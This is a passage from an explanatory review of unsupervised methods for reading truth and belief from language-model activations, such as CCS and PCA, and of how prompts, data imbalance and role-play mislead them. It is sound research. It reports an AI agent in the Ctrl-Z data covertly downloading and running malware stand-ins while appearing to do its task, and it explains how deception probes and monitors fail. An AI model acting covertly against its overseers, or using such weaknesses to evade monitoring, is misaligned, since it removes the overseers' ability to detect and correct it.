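Fry and colleagues proposed a different replacement for the CCS loss, which makes the trade-off between consistency and variance explicit. Their midpoint-displacement loss is

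L = λE[(y + z)²] − (1 − λ)E[(y − z)²],

where the weights have length one and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose. The sum y + z is twice the midpoint of the two scores and should be small. The difference y − z is the displacement between them and should be large.

Setting λ to 0 gives PCA on differences, and setting it to ½ gives 2E[yz], the quantity that Schouten and Bloem's subtraction method minimises. As λ approaches 1, the loss puts more weight on consistency.

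The settings that best imitated CCS were always close to 1. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those from CCS, compared with 0.78 between separate CCS runs and only 0.17 between PCA on differences and CCS. CCS therefore isn't just PCA in another form, and it seems to penalise shared content much more heavily. Fry and colleagues attribute this to the sigmoid function. If both texts have large scores of the same sign, the sigmoid pushes both probabilities towards 0 or both towards 1, making them almost equal.

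A low cosine similarity doesn't necessarily mean different answers. On film reviews with UnifiedQA's encoder, CCS and PCA both got 92% right, although the similarity between their directions was only 0.29. But on some datasets the accuracies were far apart:

- On BoolQ with UnifiedQA's encoder, PCA reached 78% and CCS 52%.
- On Amazon reviews with UnifiedQA's decoder, CCS reached 94% and PCA 77%.

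PCA averaged 73.1% and CCS 71.0%, whereas CCS scored higher in the original experiments. The midpoint-displacement loss reached 75.6% with the most accurate λ for each case, often close to 0. But Fry and colleagues used labels to choose λ, so this isn't a fair comparison with methods that use labels only to pick the better reading.

The formula also shows when extra weight on consistency could help. In the earlier example, truth and Alice's opinion both have y + z = 0, so their losses are −4(1 − λ) and −36(1 − λ). The opinion has the lower loss for every λ below 1, and the two tie at 1. But if the opinion's scores in a pair were 4 and −2 instead of 3 and −3, they would no longer sum to zero. Its loss would then be 4λ − 36(1 − λ), and truth would have the lower loss once λ was above about 0.89.

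With a strong consistency requirement, the search can find truth even when another feature is more prominent, provided truth flips more cleanly between a statement and its negation. There is no general reason to expect truth to do so. Similar results from CCS and PCA don't prove that consistency is irrelevant, because PCA on contrast-pair differences also favors consistent features. But when several features flip equally well, consistency can't distinguish them, and the search usually returns the most prominent one.

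Canavan and colleagues found the same tendency in 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B. They used public statements with unrelated labels for factual accuracy and political stance, and the prompt specified which label to classify. They tested CCS, PCA and random probes, along with other probes and prompting methods. Most did well when the prompt specified political stance and badly when it specified accuracy, because political stance was the more prominent feature. On comments from a news site, most methods similarly tended to classify by toxicity, even when the prompt specified something else.

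## How prompts and training data change what is found

If the search returns the most prominent feature, anything that changes prominence can change the result, including the wording of the prompt, the token and layer the activations come from, and the mix of questions in the training data. CCS leaves these choices to the researcher. Someone with labeled answers can try several options and keep the most accurate, but Burns and colleagues designed the method for use without labels.

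### Three versions of one prompt

Farquhar and colleagues tested three prompts on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Each text contained a question, a possible answer, and a request to judge whether that answer was true or false. The texts came in pairs, with one ending in "True" and the other in "False".

- The **default** prompt contained nothing else.
- The **literal** prompt began with an instruction to take each question literally, research each answer carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.
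- The **professor** prompt presented the same instruction as one given to a Professor Smith.

The instruction came word for word from TruthfulQA, which had reported that it improved models' written answers, and it was not designed to distract a probe.

On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods had poor accuracy with the default prompt. Accuracy was higher with the other two prompts, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences between prompts were less systematic on the T5 models. Accuracy on T5-11B was mostly near chance with every prompt, while k-means on T5-FLAN-XXL did clearly better with the professor prompt.

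Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would be unaffected by whether the prompt asks for a literal reading. This is a little too strong, because CCS requires the model to evaluate the truth of a text while processing it, and a prompt that warns about myths may cause the model to do this. The prompt would then change what the activations contain, as well as which feature CCS finds in them.

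But the only justification here for choosing the longer prompts is that they scored higher against the correct answers, which requires labels. Burns and colleagues also used labels to choose prompts when they tested CCS with small amounts of data. For each model and dataset, they trained on the single prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy.

### Text after the answer

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger added a few words after the answer, so the last token, which CCS reads, was no longer the answer word. A feature that represents the truth of a text should still be detectable a few tokens later.

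On UnifiedQA, the added words made no difference. On GPT-J's last layer, adding a full stop did no harm, but accuracy fell sharply when the text continued with "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:". CCS was more accurate with these endings when Roger used activations from eight layers earlier. Without the endings, it was about as accurate at that layer as at the last one.

Roger tentatively suggests that GPT-J's last layer keeps only information that helps predict the next word. Whether an answer was right often affects the text directly after it, but may matter less after a distracting phrase. This explanation fits "That's right!" better than "Mark for this question:", since the mark that follows should depend on whether the answer was right.

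Roger could not explain why probes trained with labels still worked well on the same last-layer activations. One possible explanation is that the extra words make other features vary more than truth does. Labels can still pick out the truth direction in that case, but CCS has no labels to distinguish it from the other features.

The best layer depends on the task, so moving to an earlier layer is not a general solution. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on labelled statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes for simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4. But when applied to negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. For arithmetic, probes could detect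 truth only in much later layers.

Poulis and colleagues also found that telling the model to judge correctness changed the truth directions considerably and could help a probe transfer to other factual statements. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that preceding sentences often shifted a probe's output even when they should have been irrelevant to the truth. Other probes are therefore sensitive to context too, not just CCS, but a researcher with labels can measure the loss of accuracy and choose a better layer or prompt.

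### Asking for the wrong answer

The misleading prefix that Burns and colleagues used had lowered zero-shot accuracy substantially on only one model. *Robustness of Contrast-Consistent Search to Adversarial Prompting* (2023), a study posted on the forum LessWrong, tried four additions that worked better:

- "What is the incorrect answer?" before the original prompt
- the same question after the original prompt
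- a sentence before the prompt saying that one of the choices is X, where X is the wrong answer
- the same sentence with the right answer as X

With the first addition, UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 85% to 27%, while CCS accuracy fell only from 81% to 80%. The two methods disagreed on 70% of the questions, and CCS was right in 86% of those cases. With each of the four additions, zero-shot accuracy was at most 55% and CCS accuracy at least 67%.

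The researchers conclude that CCS can serve as a falsehood detector for UnifiedQA, but there are reasons for caution. The model was following an instruction to give wrong answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that mislead people on their own initiative. On ordinary prompts, the two methods disagreed on 24% of the questions, and CCS was right in only 51% of those cases. Someone who saw a disagreement would therefore need to know that the prompt was adversarial before siding with CCS.

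Results on the other models were less encouraging. When the prefix named the wrong answer, every method fell below 31% accuracy on DeBERTa, including a probe trained with labels. Since there were only two possible answers, the methods chose the one in the prefix more than 69% of the time. A direction that separated right from wrong answers on ordinary prompts now mostly tracked the answer named in the prefix.

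These probes had also learned their directions from ordinary prompts, before the researchers added any misleading text. In the "Banana" experiment, the inserted words were already in the training data. The success on UnifiedQA shows that a direction learned from ordinary prompts can still work when the prompt changes, but not that CCS would have found that direction from the altered prompts.

### Why accuracy can still vary little between prompts

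Burns and colleagues reported that CCS's accuracy varied about half as much across prompt wordings as zero-shot accuracy did. This experiment and the TruthfulQA one measured different things, although their results appear to conflict.

Burns and colleagues trained one probe on all the wordings together, then compared its accuracy across them. They also normalised each wording separately, which removed any constant effect of the wording. Farquhar and colleagues trained new probes for each prompt and reported every run instead of only the one with the lowest loss, so their results include changes in the direction the probes find.

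Most prompts in the original experiments were ordinary rephrasings of a task. Training on several of them may discourage a probe from relying on a feature that only one wording makes prominent, but it does not prevent the probe from relying on a feature that is prominent in all of them. Farquhar and colleagues found no major difference overall between training on one wording and training on several.

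Low variation in accuracy between prompts also does not guarantee that a probe tracks truth. If all nine wordings of a task included Alice's opinion, a probe that tracked her opinion would be about 50% accurate on each, so its accuracy would hardly vary.

More data with the same prompt would not reveal that a direction depends on the prompt's wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Each direction was the difference between the average activations for prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël combined six wordings of the first kind with six of the second, keeping the task text identical. Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from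 different pairs of wordings.

The choice of wording could reverse a conclusion. On four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. These results came from a method other than CCS, but neither method determines which prompt to use.

### Harder tests on Llama 3.1

Canavan and colleagues, including Roger, published the broadest test of these problems in February 2026. They argue that earlier evaluations were too easy because truth was usually the most prominent feature, the training sets were balanced, and the model could answer every question.

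The experiments used versions of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions or give helpful answers. Most tests used the 8-billion-parameter model, and some used the 70-billion-parameter model. Each method could use unlabelled examples of a hard task and labelled examples of a much easier one. The models had to judge each statement without writing out any reasoning.

| Method | How it scores a statement | Labels used for training |
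|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Compares the model's probabilities for the two answers | None |
| Few-shot prompting with random labels | The same, after examples with random answers | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | The same, after examples the model has labelled itself over several rounds | None |
| Random probe | Projects the activations onto a random direction | None |
| CCS and PCA on differences | Use a direction found from contrast pairs | None |
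| Easy-to-hard probe | Uses a direction learned from statements comparing two numbers | Easy task |
| Supervised probe and few-shot prompting with correct labels | Show what is possible with an answer key | Hard task |

The researchers gave some help even to the methods without training labels. They chose the layer on which CCS did best on unmodified maths problems, and used test labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true".

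Several of the tests use AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and random guessing gives 0.5.

### A professor's opinion and a change of tense

The first test used the school maths problems in GSM8K. Each prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution, both written by language models, and the claim that the first was more correct than the second. The task was to judge this claim. The researchers then added one of three features, always favouring or altering a solution chosen at random:

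- **Agreement:** the prompt included "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the number that one of the solutions gave.
- **Punctuation:** one solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- **Tense:** one solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation was altered, and within 2 points when the tense was altered. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is the most prominent of the three features in the model, and tense the least.

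That is plausible, but they infer prominence from the damage each feature does, so the ranking does not independently confirm the explanation. A professor's answer, unlike a stray exclamation mark, is also normally good evidence. In this dataset it was random, but a single prompt does not reveal that. Part of the drop may therefore occur because the professor's answer changes the model's own judgement and the probe detects that judgement correctly.

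### Prompts that name the intended feature

In the tests on public statements and news-site comments, the competing features were already in the data.

The public statements come from LIAR, a dataset drawn from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. One prompt described the statement as politically left-wing, and the other described it as factually correct. With the political prompt, every method's predictions matched the political labels better than the factual ones. With the factual prompt, the same was true of every method except the ensembles of PCA directions, one of the attempted remedies. Even the predictions of the probe trained on correct and incorrect number comparisons matched the political labels better than the factual ones.

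The model's lack of knowledge may explain some of this gap. The wording of a statement often reveals its political leaning, while judging whether a claim about a state budget is correct may require facts that an 8-billion-parameter model never learned. But ignorance alone would produce answers close to chance on both labels, so it doesn't explain why answers to a factual question would correlate with political leaning.

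The news-site comments came from a dataset called Civil Comments. One prompt contained the claim that a comment was toxic, and a second contained the claim that it was sexually explicit. With the second prompt, the predictions of every method except bootstrapped few-shot prompting still matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

Changing the prompt can alter the result unintentionally, as in the TruthfulQA experiment, or fail to alter it when the researcher wants it to, as in these two tests. A researcher without labels therefore can't solve the problem just by asking for the truth more clearly.

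### Training only on wrong solutions

For the tests on imbalanced data, Canavan and colleagues used GSM8K again but showed the model one solution at a time. They varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%, then measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in the test set.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues expected imbalance to hurt CCS because normalisation makes it hard for a classifier to answer "No" to most questions. They explain this in *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, a post about their work.

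The algebra from the "Banana" experiment makes the expectation precise. Let s be +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, let s̄ be the average of s over the training set, and let t be the truth direction. If truth is the only product with the answer word, the difference within each pair after normalisation is

φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) = 2(s − s̄)·t.

In a balanced set, s̄ is 0 and the differences are 2t and −2t. If every solution is incorrect, s and s̄ are both −1 and the difference is zero. A text is then true exactly when it calls the solution false, so normalisation removes truth along with the answer word.

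With only correct solutions, CCS and PCA did much worse than on a balanced set, as the researchers expected, but they did as well or better with only incorrect ones. The same argument applies to both cases, so CCS should have failed equally in both.

One possible explanation is that the model doesn't treat all incorrect solutions alike. Suppose half the errors are obvious and represented as −1, and half are subtle and represented as −0.2. The average is −0.6, so normalisation leaves −0.4 and +0.4, and the values along the truth direction still vary. A correct solution in the test set, represented as +1, would then get 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and rank above both kinds of error. If the model represents nearly all correct solutions as close to +1, a training set of correct solutions would have much less variation along this direction.

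In this example, the ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1. But someone who labelled every solution that scored above zero as correct would accept all the subtle errors. So a good AUROC after unbalanced training doesn't mean the probe's yes-or-no labels are reliable.

### Looking for malicious commands

The second test of imbalance was closer to a real use. The Ctrl-Z dataset consists of sequences of ten commands that an AI agent (GPT-4o mini) ran on a computer. In the safe sequences, the agent tried to do its assigned task. In the malicious ones, it downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware while appearing to do the task. There were 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks, and no task appeared in both the training and test sets. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set.

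Many methods did poorly even with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues attribute this to prominent features unrelated to safety, such as text length. With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the larger model. It wasn't trained on the command data, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. On the smaller model, though, it reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data.

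Even the better scores are hard to interpret, because the safety system that produced these sequences sometimes replaced the agent's command with one from a weaker model. This had happened at least once in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that identified the weaker model's commands perfectly, but used no information about malware, would rank a safe sequence above a malicious one 58% of the time and tie in the other 42%. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be 0.58 + 0.21 = 0.79.

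That is higher than the 0.75 that CCS reached, so the score alone can't show that CCS found anything related to danger. No evidence indicates that the probes used this shortcut, but an overseer without labels would be unlikely to notice this kind of feature.

### Questions with no factual answer

The third challenge was to recognise when there is no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect solutions low scores, and opinions scores in between.

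To measure this, they compared how much the scores vary within the maths examples and within the political ones. If G stands for the maths scores, P for the political scores, and μ for the average of each, then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

When both kinds of example are equally common, the denominator equals the variance of all the scores.

| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
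|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.2 and −0.2 | 96% |
| 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 50% |
| 3 and 1 | −1 and −3 | 10% |

The first row is close to what the researchers wanted. In the second row, the method is equally confident about politics and maths. In the third, it has mainly learned to tell the two subjects apart.

With Llama 3.1 70B, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, but none of those trained without labels for the hard task reached a relative confidence of 60%. Even at 60%, if the two sets of scores had equal averages, the variance of the political scores would be two thirds that of the maths scores.

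The methods failed in different ways. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting treated political opinions as factual questions and marked all the liberal ones as correct. CCS separated maths from politics, as in the third row. Whether a question is about maths is a yes-or-no property, so by Theorem 1 a probe for it can reach zero loss. The confidence term also penalises a probe for giving an opinion a probability of 0.5, which is the intended result.

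A probe trained with labels, including a target of 0.5 for the opinions, did well, so the activations contained enough information to solve the task.

### Ensembles and easy labelled data

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they trained a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard examples and a supervised loss on labelled examples from an easy task, number comparison. They hoped that CCS would find features that matter in the hard data, while the easy task's labels would rule out features unrelated to truth.

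The other approach was to combine many directions, in case one of them tracked truth even though the most prominent one didn't. The researchers took 128 or 256 random probes, or the same number of PCA directions, and added up their scores, using two ways of setting the weights.

Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time, giving each a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half the training examples and −1 otherwise. This stops probes that point in opposite directions from cancelling out, but it doesn't favour truth. If Alice's opinion is the most prominent feature, most random probes will correlate with it somewhat, positively or negatively, so aligning them would strengthen the opinion in the combined score.

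With **easy-task weighting**, each probe's weight was proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), where AUROC was measured on the easy examples. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore counted about 55 times as much as one at chance. But if one probe out of 256 scored 0.9 and the rest were at chance, that probe would have only about 18% of the total weight. The approach also combines both remedies, since it uses easy labels to choose among directions found without them.

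The ensembles of PCA directions had mixed results. They were the only methods whose answers to the factual question on LIAR didn't follow politics more than fact. PCA directions are at right angles, so politics may have dominated only a few of them, which the others could then outweigh. But the same ensembles did not avoid toxicity on Civil Comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, the PCA ensemble with easy-task weighting ranked the maths solutions worse than some other methods did.

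The researchers also rescaled the probes so that their scores varied equally, which should have stopped the most prominent directions from dominating. This made the ensembles worse on the maths problems that included a professor's opinion, and cluster normalisation did not help CCS or PCA much on those problems. No method did well on all three challenges.

Canavan and colleagues list several limits of their study. They tested no methods that retrain the language model itself, and no weak-to-strong methods like OpenAI's. The mixture of maths and politics is artificial, and the sharp difference between the two subjects probably made it easier for some methods to sort by subject. They also left out stricter consistency requirements and models that deliberately interfere with the search.

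They mention another remedy for unbalanced data, which they didn't try: using a rough classifier, such as zero-shot prompting, to guess the labels, then selecting a training set with about equal numbers of each label. But if the classifier's guesses reflected political leaning instead of truth, the new training set would be balanced by political leaning, and the share of true statements in it would still be unknown.

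## How many directions pass, and whose beliefs they track

In December 2022, Burns argued that a language model would contain only a few truth-like features, that the model's own belief would be one of them, and that a little information beyond consistency would be enough to pick it out. If this is right, the theorem about arbitrary properties matters less, because a model has no reason to represent most of them.

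### The case for a short list

Burns started from the observation that neural networks usually learn features that help with their task and often represent them simply, sometimes as a single direction. Truth should be useful to a language model because a text that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate, just as a cheerful text will probably stay cheerful. Truth also has a logical structure that few other features share.

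Burns then considered a future model with knowledge that no human has. If its prompt contained a series of very hard questions with correct answers, Burns expected the model to continue with correct answers, since that is the best prediction of what comes next. To do so, Burns expected, it would represent whether an answer is true. Burns put the probability that such models will represent truth in a usable way at 75–80%, mostly because researchers could adjust the prompt or the training to make this happen.

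The plan for finding the model's belief rests on four hypotheses:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. It may help to represent whether a human would call an answer true, but hardly whether Bill Gates would, unless the prompt brings him up.
2. A search like CCS can list these features, for example by finding one and then looking for another that has a low loss and is uncorrelated with the first.
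3. The model's own belief is on the list.
4. A further test that needs no labels can identify it.

Choosing one of N candidates takes log₂ N bits of information. Burns expected to need one to three bits (two to eight candidates) and thought that even ten bits (1,024 candidates) would not be very different.

Suppose there are only two candidate features, one for what a human would say and one for what the model believes. Burns proposed telling them apart with questions that no human can answer. The human feature should give probabilities near 50% on these questions, while the model feature should give probabilities near 0% or 100%. A commenter objected that people can be confident and wrong, as when someone has deceived them. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people clearly have no opinion.

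This test requires a probe's output to measure confidence, which the results of Fry and colleagues make doubtful for CCS.

Burns also said that the original experiments did not test the plan. They did not show that existing models have beliefs in a meaningful sense, or that CCS can separate a model's belief from what a human would say. Burns guessed that the models of the time might represent only what a human would say.

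### Twenty directions at right angles

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger tested how many directions CCS can find. Following an idea from Nora Belrose, Roger trained one CCS probe, then a second whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on for 20 rounds.

Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds, especially on UnifiedQA. When Roger trained a single probe on all the datasets and removed its direction from the activations, the next probe was 91% accurate, compared with 92% for the first. The 91% figure comes from the second round of the same search, so it isn't separate evidence.

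Sums of these directions often worked well too. Each of the 20 directions can be included or left out, which gives 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Roger concluded that identifying the right one would take at least 20 bits, far more than the one to three that Burns had expected.

A second experiment seems to point the other way. Roger used labels to calculate the difference between the average activations of true and false texts,

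v = μ(true) − μ(false),

and removed this direction by replacing each activation x with x − (x·v / v·v) v. Both CCS and probes trained with labels then fell to about 50% accuracy. A single direction therefore contained all the information about truth that these probes could use, and CCS had not found it.

### One feature or many

An example close to one from the comments on Roger's post reconciles the two results. Suppose each activation has 20 numbers, all +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. A probe that reads any one of these numbers is perfectly accurate. The 20 probes that each read a different number have directions at right angles, and removing one direction leaves the other 19 probes intact. But removing v, which is 2 in every position, turns every activation into zeros, because the activations contain only one feature, repeated 20 times.

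Burns similarly replied that if Roger's directions all sort texts into roughly the same two groups, they are equivalent for finding the model's beliefs and should count as one. Many different flat boundaries can separate two groups of points that are far apart in a space with many dimensions. Burns took the second experiment as a sign that there was just one truth-like feature.

The second experiment doesn't prove this either. Suppose one activation number is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and another is +1 for statements most people believe and −1 for the rest. The two numbers agree on 90% of statements before we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 to each. A probe for truth is 92% accurate if it uses only the first number and 84% accurate if it uses only the second.

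True statements average (1, 0.8) and false ones (−1, −0.8). Removing the direction that runs through these two averages leaves only the direction (0.8, −1), along which both groups average zero. The best linear probe is then about 53% accurate. Removing one direction therefore removes nearly all the usable information about truth, even though the activations contained two features that disagree on one statement in ten. A commenter who plotted artificial data with two informative dimensions saw a similar loss, and suspected that the result had more to do with linear algebra than with language models.

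Researchers would have to compare the probes' answers question by question to tell whether the probes track one feature or many, because accuracy alone doesn't show how often they agree. Two probes that are 92% and 91% accurate could agree on as few as 83% of the questions, if they never make the same mistake, or on as many as 99%.

Truth and common belief coincide on most questions in an ordinary benchmark, so even 99% agreement between probes there would not show that they track the same feature. The comparison needs questions on which the candidate features differ, such as popular misconceptions that the model is known to get right. If all 20 probes still agree on those questions, Burns's reply holds. Roger's experiment rules out a unique direction, which Burns had never claimed, but it doesn't settle whether the features are few, because Roger reported accuracies and not agreement rates.

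### Why the list could be very long

A commenter on Burns's argument described a case in which the number of consistent directions grows exponentially with the number of facts. Suppose a model has a separate activation for each fact, which is +1 when a text states the fact, −1 when it states the negation, and 0 otherwise. Any direction whose weights are all +1 or −1 gives every statement and its negation opposite scores, so it is perfectly consistent. There are eight such directions for three facts and 2¹⁰⁰ for 100 facts, but in each case only one gives every true statement a positive score.

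The commenter didn't expect a real model to store facts this way, but thought it might store groups of facts, such as claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. The model could then represent truth by combining the right groups, and every other combination would pass the consistency test too. XOR features could add more candidates.

Another commenter replied that a model's parameters limit how many features it can represent, so the number can't grow exponentially. Both claims can be right, because a direction can pass the test without being a feature that the model ever uses. CCS searches over directions, so the relevant number for CCS is the larger count of all directions that pass. Burns's hypothesis is about the features the model uses, and would need some way to exclude directions that are only by-products.

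### Other people's beliefs

Even if only a few directions passed the test, it would be a problem if several were equally plausible as representations of the model's belief. Anyone with a definite opinion on a yes-or-no question accepts one answer and rejects the other, so a feature that tracks that person's opinions is as consistent across negations as one that tracks truth.

Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to have many such features, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text on the internet. They cite an earlier version of this argument by Huben, who pointed out in 2022 that language models are good at role-play. Burns had imagined a list of three views, those of a human, an aligned AI and a misaligned AI. Huben thought there could be hundreds, overlapping and disagreeing in complicated ways.

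Burns answers this with the Bill Gates example. A model may be able to work out what Gates thinks without doing so for every question it reads. The main question is therefore how many viewpoints the model's activations represent for an ordinary prompt, rather than how many the model could simulate.

Farquhar's team suspected that some viewpoints appear only with particular prompts, and that the model's own knowledge could too. They also doubted that questions too hard for humans would be enough to identify that knowledge. An advanced model might simulate other advanced systems, or a copy of itself that is wrong about the point in question, because imagining being wrong is useful for reasoning. These simulated agents could be as confident as the model on questions no human can answer.

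### Alice and the companies

In the earlier experiment, the prompt stated Alice's opinion of each review, so the probe might only have detected a repeated word. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in another experiment, which used the DBpedia task of choosing which of two topics fits a text.

Each prompt began with examples that Alice had answered. In the ordinary version, all her answers were correct. In the changed version, she gave wrong answers whenever the topic was "company", and the prompt explained that she did this because she dislikes capitalism. The text to be classified came last, without an answer from Alice. Half of these texts were about companies, and the rest covered 13 other topics.

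The researchers used only the other 13 topics to decide which side of each probe meant "correct". Otherwise, they might have reversed a probe that followed Alice and hidden the effect.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on companies while doing well on the other topics, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. PCA and k-means were mostly unaffected by Alice's answers and remained accurate on companies, although a plot of the activations showed separate clusters for her answers and the correct ones.

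A probe that always agreed with Alice would be hard to notice. If all 14 topics were equally common, it would be right on 13 of them, for an accuracy of 93%.

This is better evidence than the first Alice experiment that CCS can pick up a character's view. But as in that experiment, the probe may only detect whether an answer matches the one the model predicts, which is probably another wrong answer after Alice has made several mistakes.

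The team also looked for the beliefs of real groups but did not find them. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and checked whether CCS would find the beliefs of people with that stance. They got many probes that were inaccurate and inconsistent with each other. Chinchilla may have been too weak to detect the pattern, or the code may have had a bug. The probes also failed to generalize from the training statements to the ones the team used to interpret them. Most of the team still gave their hypothesis a 90–95% chance of being correct, and one member gave it 75%, but these estimates were all lower than before the experiment.

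The evidence that CCS finds simulated beliefs therefore comes from a character the researchers put in the prompt. The experiments didn't show that CCS finds the beliefs of a group the prompt doesn't describe.

### Properties that coincide with truth

Training a probe with labels doesn't automatically settle whose beliefs it tracks. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this alongside their CCS experiments in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Following a method by Azaria and Mitchell, they trained small neural networks on LLaMA 30b's activations for labelled statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. They then tested these probes on scientific facts and on negated versions of those facts.

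| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth-last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth-last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The extra data in the last column included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy below 50% means the probes often classified a statement and its negation the same way, which a probe for truth could not do.

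Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned some property that coincided with truth in the training data. They list many candidates, including "true and contains no negation", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by most Westerners". People can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and these properties nearly always match the labels on such statements. More varied data would rule out some of these properties, but not all.

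The advantage of CCS was that it can use statements nobody can label. But as Levinstein and Herrmann argued, its consistency test doesn't exclude properties like "true and commonly believed" either.

Later work largely overcame the failure on negations. *Truth is Universal*, by Bürger and colleagues, cites that failure as motivation. Their classifier, which did well on simple statements, also detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. This shows that the negation result was a weakness of particular probes. The other candidates on the list remain possible, since a probe for what textbooks assert could also score highly on simple facts.

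Levinstein and Herrmann add that even an accurate probe may not reveal what the model believes. They imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. This person can make excellent forecasts just by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts and buys shares according to his own predictions.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives three conditions for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. Most work on CCS tests only the first condition.

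Roger's removal experiments don't test the second condition, because they measure what other probes can still read. To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers would have to remove or reverse it while the model is running and see whether the model's answers change accordingly.

### Whether there is a belief to find

Some critics of the search for a model's own beliefs think that a base model like Chinchilla, which is trained only to predict text that people wrote, doesn't have any. One commenter on the work of Farquhar's team argued that such a model contains only simulations of the processes that produce human text. The nearest thing to its own knowledge would be a kind of average human opinion, which it adjusts for the writer or character it is simulating. Further training as an assistant might create something more like a single point of view, but it might also leave several.

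Another commenter replied with a short story. A mother bakes cookies, and her children all say they want to eat the ones in the kitchen, not knowing that their father has already eaten them. To predict what the children find when they go in, a model has to track where the cookies are as well as what the children think. Averaging the children's opinions would give the wrong continuation. It is also simpler to represent one reality and treat fiction, lies and mistakes as small departures from it than to learn each from scratch.

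The first commenter accepted that a model could learn facts this way, but doubted that it would store them recognisably differently from, say, vampire lore. The cookie example doesn't resolve this doubt, because there the model has to track what is true in the story. A feature for "true in this text" would classify vampires as real in a vampire novel.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue more generally that a language model could have beliefs, because tracking the truth might help it predict text. Some researchers had argued that a model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to saying that an investor has no beliefs because all she does is maximise profit, even though accurate beliefs about companies help her do that.

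They don't conclude that models must have beliefs, because accurate beliefs bring little benefit in some situations. They regard the question as largely empirical. Their argument only partly supports the third of Burns's hypotheses. It gives a reason why a model might represent truth, but not why that feature would be easier to find than the model's representations of what people think.

Farquhar's team agreed that relying mostly on models without assistant training was a limitation. They had hoped to study how coherent beliefs develop as training turns a model into an agent, but ran into problems with CCS first.

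### Tests with role-playing assistants

More recent experiments use models trained as assistants, which makes "the model's own belief" easier to define. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define it as the answer the ordinary helpful assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They told three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter.

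The tests covered eight existing probes for truth or deception. None was CCS, and most relied on labelled data. In the first test, each false answer came with the character's prompt and each true answer with the ordinary assistant's prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which prompt was used. In the second test, both answers came with the character's prompt.

The table shows AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked false answers above true ones.

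| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Character's private belief | Breaking an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Facts, with some instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

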